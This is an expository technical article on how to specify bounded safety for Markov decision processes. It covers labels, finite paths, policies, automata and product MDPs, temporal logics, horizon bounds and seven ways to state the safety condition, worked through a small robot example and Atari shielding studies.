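# Safety specifications for Markov decision processes over finite labelled paths

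## Markov decision processes, labels and finite paths

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent whose actions have partly random outcomes. At each step, the model is in one of its states, the agent picks an action, and the next state is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on both. A safety specification over finite labelled paths is a requirement on an MDP that marks some states as unsafe, fixes a number of steps, and specifies which runs of that length must avoid the unsafe states, from which starting states, and with what probability.

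Much of the theory comes from probabilistic model checking, which automatically checks random systems against requirements written in a formal logic. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, date some of the earliest work to the 1980s, when the main aim was to show that randomised algorithms were correct. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, often use the same models.

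Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that engineers and researchers use MDPs to model robots, randomised distributed algorithms, communication protocols and attacks on secure systems. More recently, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) models a software agent that runs on a language model as an MDP. A state is the agent's configuration (its task state, memory and record of tool calls), and the labels are facts such as "authenticated" or "budget_exceeded".

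### The model and its labels

Gross et al. (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle*, write a labelled MDP as a tuple of six parts. With A for the actions, it is M = (S, s0, A, P, AP, L), where:

- S is a finite set of states, and s0 is the initial state.
- A is a finite set of actions, and A(s) is the subset available in state s.
- P is the transition function. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. For each available action these probabilities add up to 1.
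- AP is a finite set of atomic propositions, basic facts that are either true or false in a state.
- L is the labelling function, which gives each state the set of atomic propositions true in it. In symbols, L: S → 2^AP, where 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP.

Other texts define Markov decision processes slightly differently. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) replaces the single initial state with a probability distribution over initial states. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) allows infinitely many states and actions. Work on reinforcement learning usually adds a reward function, which a safety specification need not use.

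The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Whether it holds depends on what the modeller includes in a state. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) studies agents that play Atari 2600 games from the screen image. The console's true state is its 128 bytes of memory together with some registers and timers, and a single image does not reveal all of that. The paper therefore treats the whole sequence of images and actions so far as the state. This also helps with labels, because L depends only on the state. One of the paper's labels marks a state as unsafe if the life counter has dropped since the previous state, which can't be determined from a state that holds only the current counter.

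*Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates labelling with a miniature Pac-Man game in which AP = {ghost, food}. The label L(s) contains "ghost" when the ghost and Pac-Man share a position, and "food" when Pac-Man picks up the food. The possible labels are therefore the empty set, {ghost}, {food} and {ghost, food}. A simple safety requirement needs only two classes of state, so Giacobbe and Kroening let the labelling function return "safe" or "unsafe" directly.

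### A robot with two routes

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a drawing of a robot among vats of acid to illustrate the danger of looking only a few steps ahead. By looking two squares ahead, the robot can avoid one vat, but it cannot detect that a conveyor belt will carry it into another. An MDP with six states is enough to quantify such a trap.

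The robot starts in state s0, where it can choose "short" or "long". "Short" usually leads straight to the goal g but sometimes drops the robot onto a conveyor belt with two positions, b1 and b2. "Long" leads to a corridor c, from which the robot nearly always reaches the goal. The unsafe state is u. In every state except s0, the only action is "go".

| State | Action | Next state, with probability | Label |
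|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | short | g 0.95, b1 0.05 | ∅ |
| s0 | long | c 1 | ∅ |
| c | go | g 0.99, u 0.01 | ∅ |
| b1 | go | b2 1 | ∅ |
| b2 | go | u 1 | ∅ |
| g | go | g 1 | ∅ |
| u | go | u 1 | {unsafe} |

The set AP contains the single proposition "unsafe", and ∅ is the empty set. States g and u are absorbing, so a robot that enters either one never leaves.

A robot on the belt cannot get off, but b1 and b2 are deliberately given the same label as the goal. A label describes what is true in a state, not what must follow from it, so the danger of b1 appears only in the paths that pass through it.

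### Paths, traces and the counting of steps

A finite path is a sequence s0 a0 s1 a1 … sn of states and actions in which each action is available in the state before it and each transition has a probability above zero. An infinite path meets the same conditions but has no end. In the robot example, s0 short b1 go b2 go u is a finite path, but s0 short c is not, because "short" never leads to the corridor. When the actions are obvious, we can write only the states, as in s0 b1 b2 u.

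Shao adds a self-loop to every state that has no available action, so that any finite path extends to an infinite one. In the robot example, the loops at g and u serve this purpose, so every path can continue to any length, even after the robot has arrived.

The trace of a path is the sequence of its labels, L(s0) L(s1) … L(sn). The path s0 b1 b2 u has the trace ∅ ∅ ∅ {unsafe}. The paths s0 g g g and s0 c g g both have the trace ∅ ∅ ∅ ∅, so they either both satisfy or both violate any requirement on traces. A designer who wanted to forbid the corridor would first have to add a proposition for it. Requirements that depend on the order of events can also be checked on traces. An automaton reads the labels one by one and detects a bad prefix, which is a finite trace that has already broken the requirement.

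The meaning of "trace" varies between papers. Wells, Kavraki and colleagues (2020), in *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems*, use it for the sequence of labels, as above, while Goodall and Belardinelli use it for the sequence of states.

The horizon n is the number of transitions, so a path of horizon n has n + 1 states, from s0 to sn. Goodall and Belardinelli count this way, as do Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, does too. According to its manual page *The P operator*, a step bound on an MDP property is a bound on the number of transitions.

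Giacobbe and Kroening count states instead. Their bounded path of length L has exactly L states, or fewer if it stops early at a terminal state, and so at most L − 1 transitions. They are not quite consistent, because they also describe the check as a simulation of H steps and give the number of paths as up to k^H for k actions, which fits H transitions better. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also uses the number of states as the length of a path.

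In the robot example, a check finds the accident on the belt if it covers paths with three transitions, but misses it if it covers only paths with three states. The path through b1 with three transitions is s0 b1 b2 u, which ends in the unsafe state. With three states, the path is s0 b1 b2, and all its labels are empty.

### Policies and the Markov chain that a policy induces

A policy, also called an adversary, scheduler or strategy, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. In its most general form, it maps every finite path to a probability distribution over the actions available in the path's last state, so the choice may depend on the whole history. A memoryless policy uses only the current state. A deterministic policy always puts probability 1 on a single action, and a stochastic policy may randomise. The definition does not restrict how the policy is implemented, so it may be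 a lookup table or a neural network. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies model checking to language models used as memoryless policies.

Goodall and colleagues note that memoryless policies suffice for maximising expected discounted reward but not, in general, for maximising the probability of carrying out a task that unfolds over time. Their example is a robot that must collect three items before it presses a button. If the state does not include the number of items collected, the robot needs the history to decide whether to press. Wells and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, because these can achieve the maximum probability of satisfying the kind of property they study. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) need definitions that cover any agent, so *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* allows policies that both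 randomise and use the history.

Once the policy is fixed, the agent has no choices left and only chance remains. The result is a Markov chain, which Heck and colleagues define as an MDP with exactly one action in each state. For a deterministic memoryless policy π, Shao gives the transition probabilities of the induced chain as

P_π(s, s′) = P(s, π(s), s′).

If a memoryless policy π is randomised, P_π(s, s′) is the average of P(s, a, s′) over the actions a, weighted by the probability π assigns to each action in s. For example, if the robot picks "short" in s0 with probability q, the chain moves from s0 to g with probability 0.95q, to b1 with probability 0.05q and to c with probability 1 − q.

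A history-dependent policy needs a larger chain because it may choose different actions on different visits to the same state. Wells and colleagues use the finite paths of the MDP as the states of the chain, which can make the chain infinite even when the MDP is small. Under "long", the robot can visit only s0, c, g and u, but the sequence of paths s0, s0 c, s0 c g, s0 c g g and so on is infinite.

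### The probability of a path

An MDP assigns probabilities to paths only once a policy is fixed. The PRISM lecture notes first resolve the choices, which yields a Markov chain, and then measure sets of paths in that chain. The probability that the robot ends in u therefore depends on the policy, and is 0.05 under "short" and 0.01 under "long".

Given a policy, the probability of a finite path from s0 is a product with two factors for each step, one for the agent's choice and one for chance:

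Pr(s0 a0 s1 … sn) = product over i = 0, …, n − 1 of π(ai | s0 a0 … si) × P(si, ai, si+1).

In an example from Goodall and colleagues, a finite path has probability 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14. The 0.7 and 0.5 are transition probabilities, and the 0.4 is the probability that a stochastic policy picks the second action. If the policy is deterministic, the action probabilities are all 1, so the path's probability is the product of the transition probabilities.

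Strictly speaking, the product is the probability of the set of all infinite paths that begin with the given finite path, which Wells and colleagues call the path's cylinder set. Two different finite paths with the same number of transitions have cylinder sets that do not overlap, so their probabilities can be added. The cylinder sets of paths of different lengths can overlap. For example, every infinite path that begins with s0 c g also begins with s0 c, so adding the two probabilities would count those paths twice.

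With three transitions, each first action allows exactly two paths:

| First action | Path | Probability | Every state safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | s0 g g g | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 | yes |
| short | s0 b1 b2 u | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 | no |
| long | s0 c g g | 1 × 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 | yes |
| long | s0 c u u | 1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | no |

The probability of staying safe up to horizon n is the sum of the probabilities of all paths with n transitions on which every state is safe, including the first and last. Checking only the last state is enough here because u is absorbing, but it would miss violations in a model where the agent could leave the unsafe state. Listing the paths with one and two transitions in the same way gives the remaining values.

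| First action | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| long | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

At n = 1 the two actions are equally good. At n = 2 "short" looks better, because the accident in the corridor can already have happened, while the robot on the belt has only reached b2. At n = 3 "short" is worse, and the values don't change after that because every path has ended in g or u by then. A robot that picks "short" with probability q stays safe with probability 0.99 + 0.01q at n = 2 and 0.99 − 0.04q at n = 3, so at n = 2 taking the risky route more often appears to make the robot safer.

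All these values are for runs that start in s0. If a run starts in b1 instead, the robot stays safe with probability 1 at n = 1 and 0 at n = 2 under any policy. A condition on a state or a policy must therefore specify where its paths begin.

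## Writing the property as labels, an automaton and a horizon

The specification has to define a violation before anyone chooses start states. For many rules, a label on each state is enough. A rule about the order of events also needs an automaton to track earlier events, and a check that stops after finitely many steps needs a horizon.

### Invariants and the source of their labels

An invariant is a rule that every state on a path must satisfy on its own, such as "never be in u". The designer can mark states as safe or unsafe directly, or write a propositional formula over the atomic propositions. In their 2023 paper, Goodall and Belardinelli give the example

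¬collision ∧ (red-light ⇒ stop),

which means "no collision, and stop at a red light". The connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ⇒ for "if … then") have their usual meaning. Three propositions allow eight different labels. Under this formula ∅, {stop} and {red-light, stop} are safe and the other five are unsafe, so the formula is a compact way to write a safe/unsafe labelling. It considers one moment at a time. A car that stops one step after the light turns red has already broken it.

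Computing the labels is often the harder task. Giacobbe and Kroening wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 Atari games (their paper gives both 30 and 31) and call the choice of properties highly subjective. In principle they could have read each label from the console's memory, but they found the memory hard to interpret even for simple properties, so they compute labels from the history of actions, screen images, life counts and rewards.

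The life counter gives the simplest labels. The rule "unsafe if the counter has dropped" works in every game that has a counter, but it labels every cause of death the same way. Rewards allow more specific labels. In Boxing, the opponent knocks the agent out by landing 100 hits, and nothing else lowers the agent's score. A function that adds up the negative rewards can therefore label a state unsafe once the total reaches −100. In a game with a second way to lose points, the same function would give wrong labels.

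Some events can't be identified from the reward or the life count alone. In Assault, a player who fires too often overheats the gun, and the penalty is the same as for any other death. To label overheating separately, Giacobbe and Kroening look for pixels of particular colours in particular places. For other properties, they track the positions of objects on the screen. They report that pixel labels take by far the most work and are the most prone to mistakes. Every later calculation uses the labels without checking them, so if the pixel rule misses an overheated gun, even an exhaustive check will report the run as safe.

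The library also has two classes of property that Giacobbe and Kroening expected agents to find easy. A property is *shallow* if, whenever a run reaches an unsafe state, a safe strategy still existed from some state at most 10 frames earlier. Overheating in Assault is shallow because the player can avoid it by not firing, even in the frame just before. Stepping out of bounds in DoubleDunk is also shallow because moving the other way a few frames earlier would have kept the player on the court.

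A property is *minimal* if an agent must satisfy it to score at least 10% of the human reference level. Bowling:no-hit, which marks a state as unsafe when the ball misses every pin, is minimal but not shallow, because the throw that causes the miss happens hundreds of frames earlier. The labels "gun overheated" and "all pins missed" are equally simple, but they need very different horizons because the delay between mistake and violation depends on the game.

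### Bad prefixes

A rule such as "never use the corridor twice without a pause in between" isn't an invariant of the original states, because whether a visit to the corridor is allowed depends on what happened earlier.

To cover such rules, the theory treats a property as the set P of infinite traces that satisfy the rule. A finite trace is a bad prefix for P if no infinite trace that begins with it belongs to P. P is a safety property if every infinite trace outside P has a bad prefix, so any violation shows up after finitely many steps. In the Pac-Man example of Goodall and colleagues, "never meet the ghost" is a safety property. "Eventually eat the food" is not, because Pac-Man might still eat the food at the next step, however long he has gone without it. They call it a liveness property.

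A safety property is regular if a deterministic finite automaton can recognise exactly its bad prefixes. Such an automaton has finitely many states and moves to exactly one next state for each label it reads. Many practical rules are regular, but some safety properties are not. For example, "at no point have there been more returns than loans" is a safety property but is not regular, because an automaton for it would have to count outstanding loans, and that number has no upper limit.

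Designers often write these rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to propositional logic:

- X φ: φ holds at the next step.
- G φ: φ holds now and at every later step.
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ: ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step until then.

Goodall and colleagues define a safety fragment of LTL that allows "and", "or", X and G, but permits negation only directly in front of an atomic proposition. Unrestricted negation would make F expressible, since F φ means the same as ¬G¬φ. They also exclude U, because φ U ψ requires ψ to hold eventually. Every formula in the fragment has a finite automaton that recognises its bad prefixes. Such automata can also express regular safety properties that no LTL formula captures, such as "p holds at every second step".

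### From an automaton to a product MDP

Suppose a robot makes repeated trips from a depot d through a corridor c, and its motor must cool down at a rest point r between trips. When the rest point is occupied, the robot stays at the depot.

| State | Label | Action | Next state, with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | ∅ | enter | c 1 |
| d | ∅ | rest | r 0.9, d 0.1 |
| c | {corridor} | go | d 1 |
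| r | {pause} | go | d 1 |

The automaton for the corridor rule needs three states. It starts in q0.

| Automaton state | Meaning | After ∅ | After {corridor} | After {pause} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | no trip since the last pause | q0 | q1 | q0 |
| q1 | one trip since the last pause | q1 | q2 | q0 |
| q2 | rule broken | q2 | q2 | q2 |

The trace ∅ {corridor} ∅ {corridor} takes the automaton to q2, so it is a bad prefix. If {pause} occurred between the two visits, the automaton would return to q0 before the second visit. The automaton counts two consecutive {corridor} labels as two visits, which is correct in this model because the robot always leaves c after one step. If the robot could stay in c, the designer would need another automaton state to distinguish staying from entering.

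The product MDP combines the two tables:

1. Its states are pairs (s, q) of a model state and an automaton state. Here there are 3 × 3 = 9 pairs.
2. The automaton reads the label of the start state before the first action. The depot has the label ∅, so the product starts in (d, q0).
3. An action moves the model from s to s′ with its usual probability, and the automaton moves from q to the state it reaches by reading L(s′).
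4. A pair is unsafe if its automaton state is q2.

| Product state | Action | Next product state, with probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (d, q0) | enter | (c, q1) 1 | ∅ |
| (d, q0) | rest | (r, q0) 0.9, (d, q0) 0.1 | ∅ |
| (c, q1) | go | (d, q1) 1 | ∅ |
| (r, q0) | go | (d, q0) 1 | ∅ |
| (d, q1) | enter | (c, q2) 1 | ∅ |
| (d, q1) | rest | (r, q0) 0.9, (d, q1) 0.1 | ∅ |
| (c, q2) | go | (d, q2) 1 | {unsafe} |

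The table leaves out the actions from (d, q2) and (r, q2), which are also unsafe and lead only to other pairs with q2. The robot never reaches (c, q0) or (r, q1).

Reading the first label matters whenever the start state already creates an obligation. Goodall and colleagues give the example of the rule G(a → X b), "whenever a holds, b must hold next", in a model whose start state s1 has the label {a, b}. Reading that label takes the automaton to q1, where the next label must contain b. With probability 0.3, the model then moves to s3, whose label {a} lacks b, which breaks the rule. A product that started in (s1, q0) would miss this violation.

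The construction turns the corridor rule into an invariant: avoid the label "unsafe". It also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because the automaton is deterministic, each path of the original model has exactly one counterpart in the product, with the same actions and probabilities. The path breaks the rule exactly when its counterpart reaches an unsafe pair. Hence, for any policy,

Pr(the rule holds) = 1 − Pr(the product ever reaches "unsafe").

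Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, prove this equation for every regular safety property. Using it requires a larger model, with up to |S| × |Q| states for an automaton with |Q| states.

The product also gives the policy the memory it needs. Suppose a policy depends only on the robot's location. If it always enters from the depot, it breaks the rule on the third transition. If it always rests there, it is safe but never makes a trip. If it randomises between the two, it eventually breaks the rule with probability 1. In the product, the policy "enter in (d, q0), rest in (d, q1)" makes trips for ever without a violation. More generally, Goodall and colleagues note that there is always a memoryless policy on the product that achieves the highest possible probability of safety.

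### Two rules for Seaquest

In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers and can replenish its oxygen only at the surface. The 2023 paper by Goodall and Belardinelli treats safety in this game as an invariant:

(surface ⇒ diver) ∧ ¬hit ∧ ¬out-of-oxygen.

Every state at the surface without a diver is then unsafe, even if the submarine has yet to make its first dive. Their 2026 paper replaces the invariant with two temporal rules, which they use in separate experiments. The first is

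G((surface ∧ X ¬surface) → G(surface → diver)) ∧ G ¬out-of-oxygen ∧ G ¬hit.

Goodall and Belardinelli require that the submarine surface only with a diver aboard, never run out of oxygen and never get hit by an enemy. The diver requirement takes effect when the submarine leaves the surface. They report an automaton with five states, which is exactly how many the formula needs. Before the submarine first leaves the surface, the automaton must distinguish being underwater, being at the surface with a diver, and being at the surface without one. The other two states are "has left the surface" and "rule broken".

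The formula is slightly stricter than the explanation. G includes the present moment, so the inner G applies to the last state before the dive, when the submarine is still at the surface. If a game starts at the surface with no diver aboard, the first dive violates the formula. An X in front of the inner G would exempt that state, and four automaton states would then be enough.

The second rule sets a deadline:

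G(diver → F≤30 surface).

Once a diver is aboard, the submarine must reach the surface within 30 steps. This is a safety property even though it uses F, because F≤30 surface is short for "surface now, or at the next step, and so on up to the thirtieth". Without the deadline, the rule would have no bad prefixes.

The automaton for this rule is essentially a countdown. If the 30 steps are 30 transitions after the state in which the diver label appears, the automaton needs 32 states: one for "no deadline running", 30 for the steps remaining and one for "rule broken". Goodall and Belardinelli report 31, which fits a deadline of 30 states that includes the one with the diver. Counting states instead of transitions in a horizon makes the same difference of one.

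The product of the MDP and the automaton is built for tabular problems but not for Seaquest. In Seaquest, a neural network with an internal memory learns to predict violations from the history, so its memory has to track what the automaton's state would otherwise record.

### Logic on finite traces

A bounded check covers only finite traces, so one option is linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), which has the same formulas as LTL but evaluates them on a trace that ends. Wells and colleagues define X φ as true only if there is a next step and φ holds there, so X φ is false at the last step for every φ.

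This changes which unfinished traces count as violations. In LTLf, the trace ∅ {a} violates the earlier formula G(a → X b) because b never follows. In the safety fragment of LTL, a finite trace counts as a violation only if no continuation of it satisfies the formula. The trace ∅ {a} is therefore not a bad prefix, because b could still hold at the next step.

Wells and colleagues then say that a path satisfies an LTLf formula if at least one of its prefixes does. This definition suits a task such as assembling an object, where the system can declare itself finished once it has succeeded, but it does not suit an invariant. The formula G ¬unsafe is true of the one-state prefix s0 whenever s0 is safe, so every path with a safe start would satisfy it, including one that reaches u two steps later.

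A safety rule must hold in every prefix of a trace. In *Shielded FOND*, Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues define safety rules this way for planning problems in which actions have several possible outcomes without stated probabilities. Their examples are a robot that must always keep a certain amount of battery charge and a cleaning robot that may not leave a room until the room is clean. They write each rule as a formula in a logic whose operators refer only to the past. Requiring such a formula to hold in every prefix can express every safety property of finite traces.

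Two of the past operators are Y φ, "φ held at the previous step", and φ S ψ, "ψ held at some point, and φ has held ever since". The corridor rule becomes

¬(corridor ∧ Y(¬pause S corridor)).

The robot must not be in the corridor now if it has already been there with no pause since. To evaluate such formulas step by step, Bonassi and colleagues store the truth value of each part that refers to the previous step. Here a single bit m is enough. It starts as false, and after each state its new value is

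corridor ∨ (¬pause ∧ old m).

This bit encodes the automaton's state, with false for q0 and true for q1. They also tried testing the rule as a goal on the completed trace. This is logically equivalent if the goal includes "the rule has always held", but it lets the planner reach many states from which it can no longer succeed. Blocking further actions as soon as the rule fails, or blocking the actions that would break it, worked much better in their experiments.

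### When a finite horizon proves permanent safety

A path satisfies bounded safety up to horizon n, written □≤n Ψ, if each of its states from s0 to sn satisfies the safety formula Ψ. Under one condition, checking the path up to a large enough n determines whether all its states satisfy Ψ, including those after sn.

In a finite MDP with |S| states and a memoryless policy, if no path with |S| − 1 transitions from the start state s0 contains an unsafe state, then no path of any length from s0 does.

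To prove this, suppose some path reaches an unsafe state, and choose one with as few transitions as possible. If a state appeared twice on it, we could cut out the part between the two visits. The shorter path would still be possible, because a memoryless policy gives each action the same probability on both visits. But we chose the shortest path, so no state can appear twice. The path therefore has at most |S| states and |S| − 1 transitions. If it has fewer transitions, we can extend it to exactly |S| − 1, since every state has at least one successor. This contradicts the assumption that all paths of that length are safe.

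No smaller number works for every model. If |S| states form a line and only the last is unsafe, the agent needs all |S| − 1 transitions to get from the first state to the last. The result depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are.

The bound can fail when the policy has memory. The robot in the corridor example could rest successfully a thousand times and then enter the corridor twice in a row. If a policy chooses actions from the current state and a memory with m possible values, and updates that memory deterministically, the same proof applies to the |S| × m combinations. The automaton also counts as memory, so the bound has to be calculated from the product states. In the corridor example, the original model has three states, so |S| − 1 is 2, but under the policy "always enter" the robot breaks the corridor rule on its third transition. The product has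 nine states, so the correct bound is 8.

For large models the bound is correct but useless. The 128 bytes of memory in an Atari 2600 have 2^1024 possible contents, or about 10^308, not counting the registers and timers.

### Why a probability limit is different

Many specifications allow a small risk, for example a probability of at most p that a run ever becomes unsafe. No horizon chosen from only p and the number of states is long enough to decide whether such a condition holds for every Markov decision process.

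A model with two states is enough to prove this. At each step, the agent moves from the safe state to the unsafe one with probability a and otherwise stays where it is. The probability of a violation within n steps is

p_n = 1 − (1 − a)^n.

For any a above zero, p_n tends to 1 as n grows, so a run eventually becomes unsafe with probability 1. The system can still pass the check at any finite horizon n and for any limit p between 0 and 1, because setting a = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n) makes p_n exactly p. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.01, this value of a is about 0.00001.

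For a particular model, a bounded calculation can still bound the probability of a violation over the whole run. Let p_n be the probability of a violation within n steps. It never decreases as n grows, so if p_n exceeds the limit p for any n, the whole-run probability does too. Confirming that the whole-run probability stays within the limit also requires an upper bound. Let r_n be the probability that after n steps the run has not become unsafe but still could. The whole-run probability then lies between p_n and p_n + r_n. In a finite Markov chain, r_n tends to zero because, as Goodall and colleagues note, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves.

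Suppose that at each step a robot has an accident with probability 0.01, reaches a permanently safe goal with probability 0.09 and otherwise continues. The probability that it ever has an accident is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1. After 10 steps, the bounds on this probability are about 0.065 and 0.414. After 50 steps, they are about 0.0995 and 0.1046. If the limit is p = 0.1, the system satisfies it. However, the limit lies between the two bounds at every finite horizon, so the bounds never establish whether the system satisfies it.

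For some models, a finite horizon gives the exact value. For the robot with two routes, r_3 is zero, so the value at n = 3 is exact.

### Runs that end early

An episode may finish before the horizon, so the specification must define how to treat the missing steps. Giacobbe and Kroening always label the terminal state "safe", so a run that was safe until it ended counts as safe. With this convention, a violation on the last move must appear in a state before the terminal one. If a game went directly from a safe state to the terminal state when the player lost the last life, the run would count as safe despite the loss.

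For rules with memory, whether a trace violates the rule can depend on how we treat the end of the trace. Suppose a submarine picks up a diver under the second Seaquest rule, and the game ends 10 steps later with the submarine still underwater. If the trace stops there, it contains no bad prefix and the rule is not violated. If the terminal state repeats forever with an empty label, the countdown continues and the rule is violated 20 steps after the game ends. If we evaluate the formula in LTLf on the completed trace, it is false as soon as the game ends, because the submarine never surfaced.

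One remedy is to make the ending visible in the labels. To translate LTLf into ordinary LTL, Wells and colleagues add a terminal state and a proposition "alive", which is true in every other state. The same proposition is useful in safety rules. A designer who wants the end of the game to cancel the deadline can write

G(diver → F≤30 (surface ∨ ¬alive)).

When an evaluator imposes a time limit, a safe result covers only the time up to that limit. For example, Giacobbe and Kroening limit episodes to five minutes, although the game itself could go on.

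### Assuming that danger shows within a fixed time

Some methods use a finite horizon to enforce a limit on the whole run, so they need an assumption that connects the two. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli assume that there is a finite horizon H* for which the following holds whenever the agent takes an action and then follows a given policy. If the probability of becoming unsafe within H* steps is below ε_t, the risk allowed at step t, then the probability of ever becoming unsafe is also below ε_t.

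They motivate the assumption with physical examples. A car that is already too close to an obstacle to stop will hit it within a bounded time, and a submarine that fails to resurface will run out of oxygen within a finite time.

For a fixed memoryless policy on a finite product MDP and a fixed threshold, such a horizon almost always exists. If the whole-run probability is above the threshold, the bounded probability reaches the threshold after finitely many steps, and there are only finitely many states and actions. The exception is when the whole-run probability equals the threshold and the bounded values approach it without reaching it, as in the example with the limit of 0.1.

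H* can be hard to use in practice because it may be very large, and we can know that it exists without knowing its size. In the two-state model with a = 0.00001, a threshold of 0.01 requires 1,006 steps. If a is a hundred times smaller, the same threshold requires about 100,000.

Goodall and Belardinelli suggest choosing H* from knowledge of the environment, or increasing it until the agent reaches the desired level of safety. As a rule of thumb, they recommend setting it to the greatest distance in the automaton from its initial state to a violation. This makes sense for the Seaquest deadline, where the delay is part of the rule and the automaton counts it. It can fail when the delay comes from the environment. For the invariant "never be in u", the automaton has only two states and the distance is 1, but a robot that takes the short route and lands on the conveyor belt reaches u on the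 third transition. With a threshold of 0.03, a check with H* = 1 or 2 would find no risk and accept the short route, although the true risk is 0.05.

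## Choosing which start states and paths the condition covers

Labels and a horizon are enough to classify a single path as safe or unsafe. But an agent in an MDP can produce many paths, some safe and some not, so a requirement on the agent must also specify which paths must be safe and from which states. Researchers have used "bounded safety" to mean both that every path from s0 is safe and that, from every state, the agent's action begins at least one safe path.

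### Seven conditions

Let n be the horizon, Ψ the safety formula and Δ the allowed risk, with 0 ≤ Δ < 1. Let π be a policy that picks one action π(s) in each state s. Let v_π(s) be the probability that a run from s under π satisfies Ψ in every state up to horizon n. The start states form a finite set I, and μ(s) is the probability that a run starts in s.

- (a) One path is safe: ρ ⊨ □≤n Ψ. All n + 1 states on the path ρ satisfy Ψ.
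- (b) All paths from s under π are safe: ρ ⊨ □≤n Ψ for every path ρ with n transitions that begins in s and has a probability above zero under π.
- (c) State s satisfies Δ-bounded safety under π: v_π(s) ≥ 1 − Δ. The next n steps are all safe with probability at least 1 − Δ.
- (d) Some policy makes s safe: the maximum of v_π′(s) over all policies π′ is at least 1 − Δ.
- (e) The policy-level condition: in every state, π picks an action that begins some safe path, unless no safe path exists. In symbols, with Paths(s) for all paths with n transitions that the MDP allows from s, every state s satisfies (∃ρ ∈ Paths(s): ρ begins with π(s) and ρ ⊨ □≤n Ψ) or (∀ρ ∈ Paths(s): ρ ⊭ □≤n Ψ).
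- (f) The limit holds from every start state: v_π(s) ≥ 1 − Δ for every s in I.
- (g) The limit holds on average over the start distribution: the sum of μ(s) v_π(s) over all s in I is at least 1 − Δ.

Condition (e) is the bounded form of equation 2 in the Atari paper by Giacobbe and Kroening. Their bound H counts states, so it corresponds to n = H − 1. The paths in (b) are those that the policy π can produce, whereas (e) covers all paths that the MDP allows, so a path in (e) may continue after its first action with actions that π would never pick.

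### The seven conditions on the robot example

Suppose the robot with two routes has n = 3 and Δ = 0.03, and that half of its runs start in s0 and half at the goal g, where it may still be standing after its previous run. The robot has a choice only in s0, so there are two deterministic memoryless policies.

| Condition | Always "short" | Always "long" |
|---|---|---|
| (a) for the likelier path from s0 | passes: s0 g g g | passes: s0 c g g |
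| (a) for the other path from s0 | fails: s0 b1 b2 u | fails: s0 c u u |
| (b) at s0 | fails | fails |
| (b) at b1 | fails | fails |
| (c) at s0 | fails: 0.95 | passes: 0.99 |
| (c) at b1 | fails: 0 | fails: 0 |
| (d) at s0 | passes: the best policy achieves 0.99 | the same |
| (d) at b1 | fails: every policy gives 0 | the same |
| (e) | passes | passes |
| (f) for s0 and g | fails: 0.95 from s0 | passes: 0.99 and 1 |
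| (g) for s0 and g | passes: 0.975 | passes: 0.995 |

The policy-level condition accepts both routes, although "short" carries a 5% risk and "long" only 1%. In s0, "short" begins the safe path s0 g g g, and one safe path is enough, whatever its probability. If the robot landed on the belt 95% of the time instead of 5%, "short" would still pass.

State b1 fails (b) and (c) under any policy because its only path with three transitions, b1 b2 u u, is unsafe. Any action is acceptable under (e) because there is no safe path to choose.

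Requiring (c) in every state, to make it a condition on the whole policy, would reject "long" because of b1, a state that "long" never visits. It would also reject every policy in any model with an unsafe state, because a path that begins in that state is unsafe from the start. If (c) were required only in states that the policy can reach, "long" would still fail, because it reaches the unsafe state u with probability 0.01. Only a policy that never reaches an unsafe state could pass.

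A risk limit above zero is therefore useful for a start state, or for the state the agent occupies when it makes a decision, but not for all states at once. Heck and colleagues define a policy as safe if the probability of ever reaching a bad state from the single initial state s0 is within the limit. Their definition places no separate limit on later states. With a limit of 0.05, "short" would be safe, even though 5% of its runs enter b1, from which an accident is certain.

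### Δ-bounded safety in probabilistic logic

Condition (c) grew out of work on the same Atari games. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), Goodall and Belardinelli expressed Giacobbe and Kroening's notion of bounded safety in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a logic for requirements such as "with probability at least 0.99, the system stays safe for ten steps". They called the result ε-bounded safety. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from the same year, they write Δ instead of ε.

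PCTL has two kinds of formula. State formulas are true or false in a state, and path formulas are true or false of a path. A state formula may use atomic propositions, ¬, ∧ and the operator P_J(φ), where φ is a path formula and J is a set of probabilities. State s satisfies P_J(φ) if the probability that a run from s satisfies φ lies in J. Path formulas use X, U and the bounded operator Φ1 U≤n Φ2, which requires Φ2 to hold after at most n transitions and Φ1 to hold until then. In this notation, Δ-bounded safety is

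s ⊨ P≥1−Δ(□≤n Ψ).

The basic grammar has no symbol □≤n and allows no negation in front of a path formula, so this is an abbreviation for P≤Δ(true U≤n ¬Ψ), which means that the run violates Ψ within n transitions with probability at most Δ. Since P_J(φ) is a state formula, it can also appear inside another formula, for example to limit the probability of entering a state that is itself too risky.

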